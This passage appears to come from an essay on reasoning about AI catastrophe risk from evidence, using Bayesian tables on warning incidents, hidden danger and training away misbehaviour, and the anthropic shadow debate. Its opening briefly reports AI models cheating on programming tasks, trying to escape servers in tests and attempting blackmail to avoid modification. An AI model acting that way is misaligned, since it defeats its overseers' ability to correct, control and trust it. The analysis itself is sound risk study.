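The incidents of July 2026 were warnings by most people's standards, and Yudkowsky and Soares had already listed others in 2025, including models that cheated on programming tasks, tried to escape their servers in laboratory tests, and attempted blackmail to avoid being modified. These examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI catastrophe would come without warning. If those behaviours are early forms of the feared catastrophe, then it has precursors, and the main problem is that people may not act on them.

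The table above doesn't work for such a record because it assumes that safe development never produces warnings, so a single incident would prove that development was dangerous. But immature, controllable software can also do alarming things. Suppose the incidents so far had a 90% chance of happening if development is dangerous in the visible way. The conclusion then depends on how likely they were otherwise.

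| Chance of such incidents if development is safe or the danger is hidden | Total danger afterwards | Hidden danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 10% |
| 60% | 48% | 9% |
| 10% | 82% | 3% |

In the first row, the incidents are equally likely in every case, so they don't change the estimate of danger. In the last row, they more than double it. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the Hugging Face break-in and still draw very different conclusions. Hidden danger becomes less likely in the lower rows but remains possible, because a world could contain both clumsy agents that people catch and a separate danger that they miss.

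A record that becomes clean after developers train away misbehaviour is weaker evidence of safety than one that was clean from the start. Suppose such training raises the chance of a clean record from 10% to 60% when development is dangerous in the visible way. With the original starting probabilities, a clean record would then lower the total probability of danger from 40% to only 31%, rather than to 17%.

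### What survivors cannot observe

Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this can make the past look safer than it was. Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in the past, with probability P, and a probability Q that the ancestors of today's observers would have survived it. Among the histories that contain observers, the share with the catastrophe in their past is:

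P × Q ÷ (1 − P + P × Q)

If a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening, and a 10% chance of leaving survivors if it did, only about 9% of histories with observers would include it. Those observers might greatly underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. The underestimate is largest for the worst events, such as very large asteroid impacts. The Moon's craters provide a partial check, because an impact on the Moon would not have prevented humans from evolving on Earth.

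The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees. His *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) argues that these unobservable histories do not bias risk estimates in the way that missing failures bias a study of successful companies. The disagreement affects how to apply the rule of three. Suppose humanity has survived 100 near misses, each of which could have ended in extinction. The rule puts the chance of extinction per near miss below about 3%. A believer in the anthropic shadow can object that anyone alive to count will find 100 harmless outcomes, whether the true chance is 1% or 10%. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, however, it strongly favors the lower risk, because humanity would have had a 37% chance of surviving all 100 near misses at 1% and about a 0.003% chance at 10%.

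In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the 200,000 years or so that our species has survived to calculate that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. They judged that observation selection was unlikely to change the result much. But they offered no such bound for dangers that earlier humans never faced, which would include AI.

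Observation selection has probably had little effect on the AI record so far, since few people think past systems had much chance of causing extinction, and lesser disasters leave survivors who can report them. The effect would matter more if future systems came close to causing extinction several times and people took each escape as evidence of safety. Scoring each near miss by the safeguards that remained, as nuclear regulators do, would largely avoid the dispute, because the score doesn't depend on how many earlier near misses humanity has survived.
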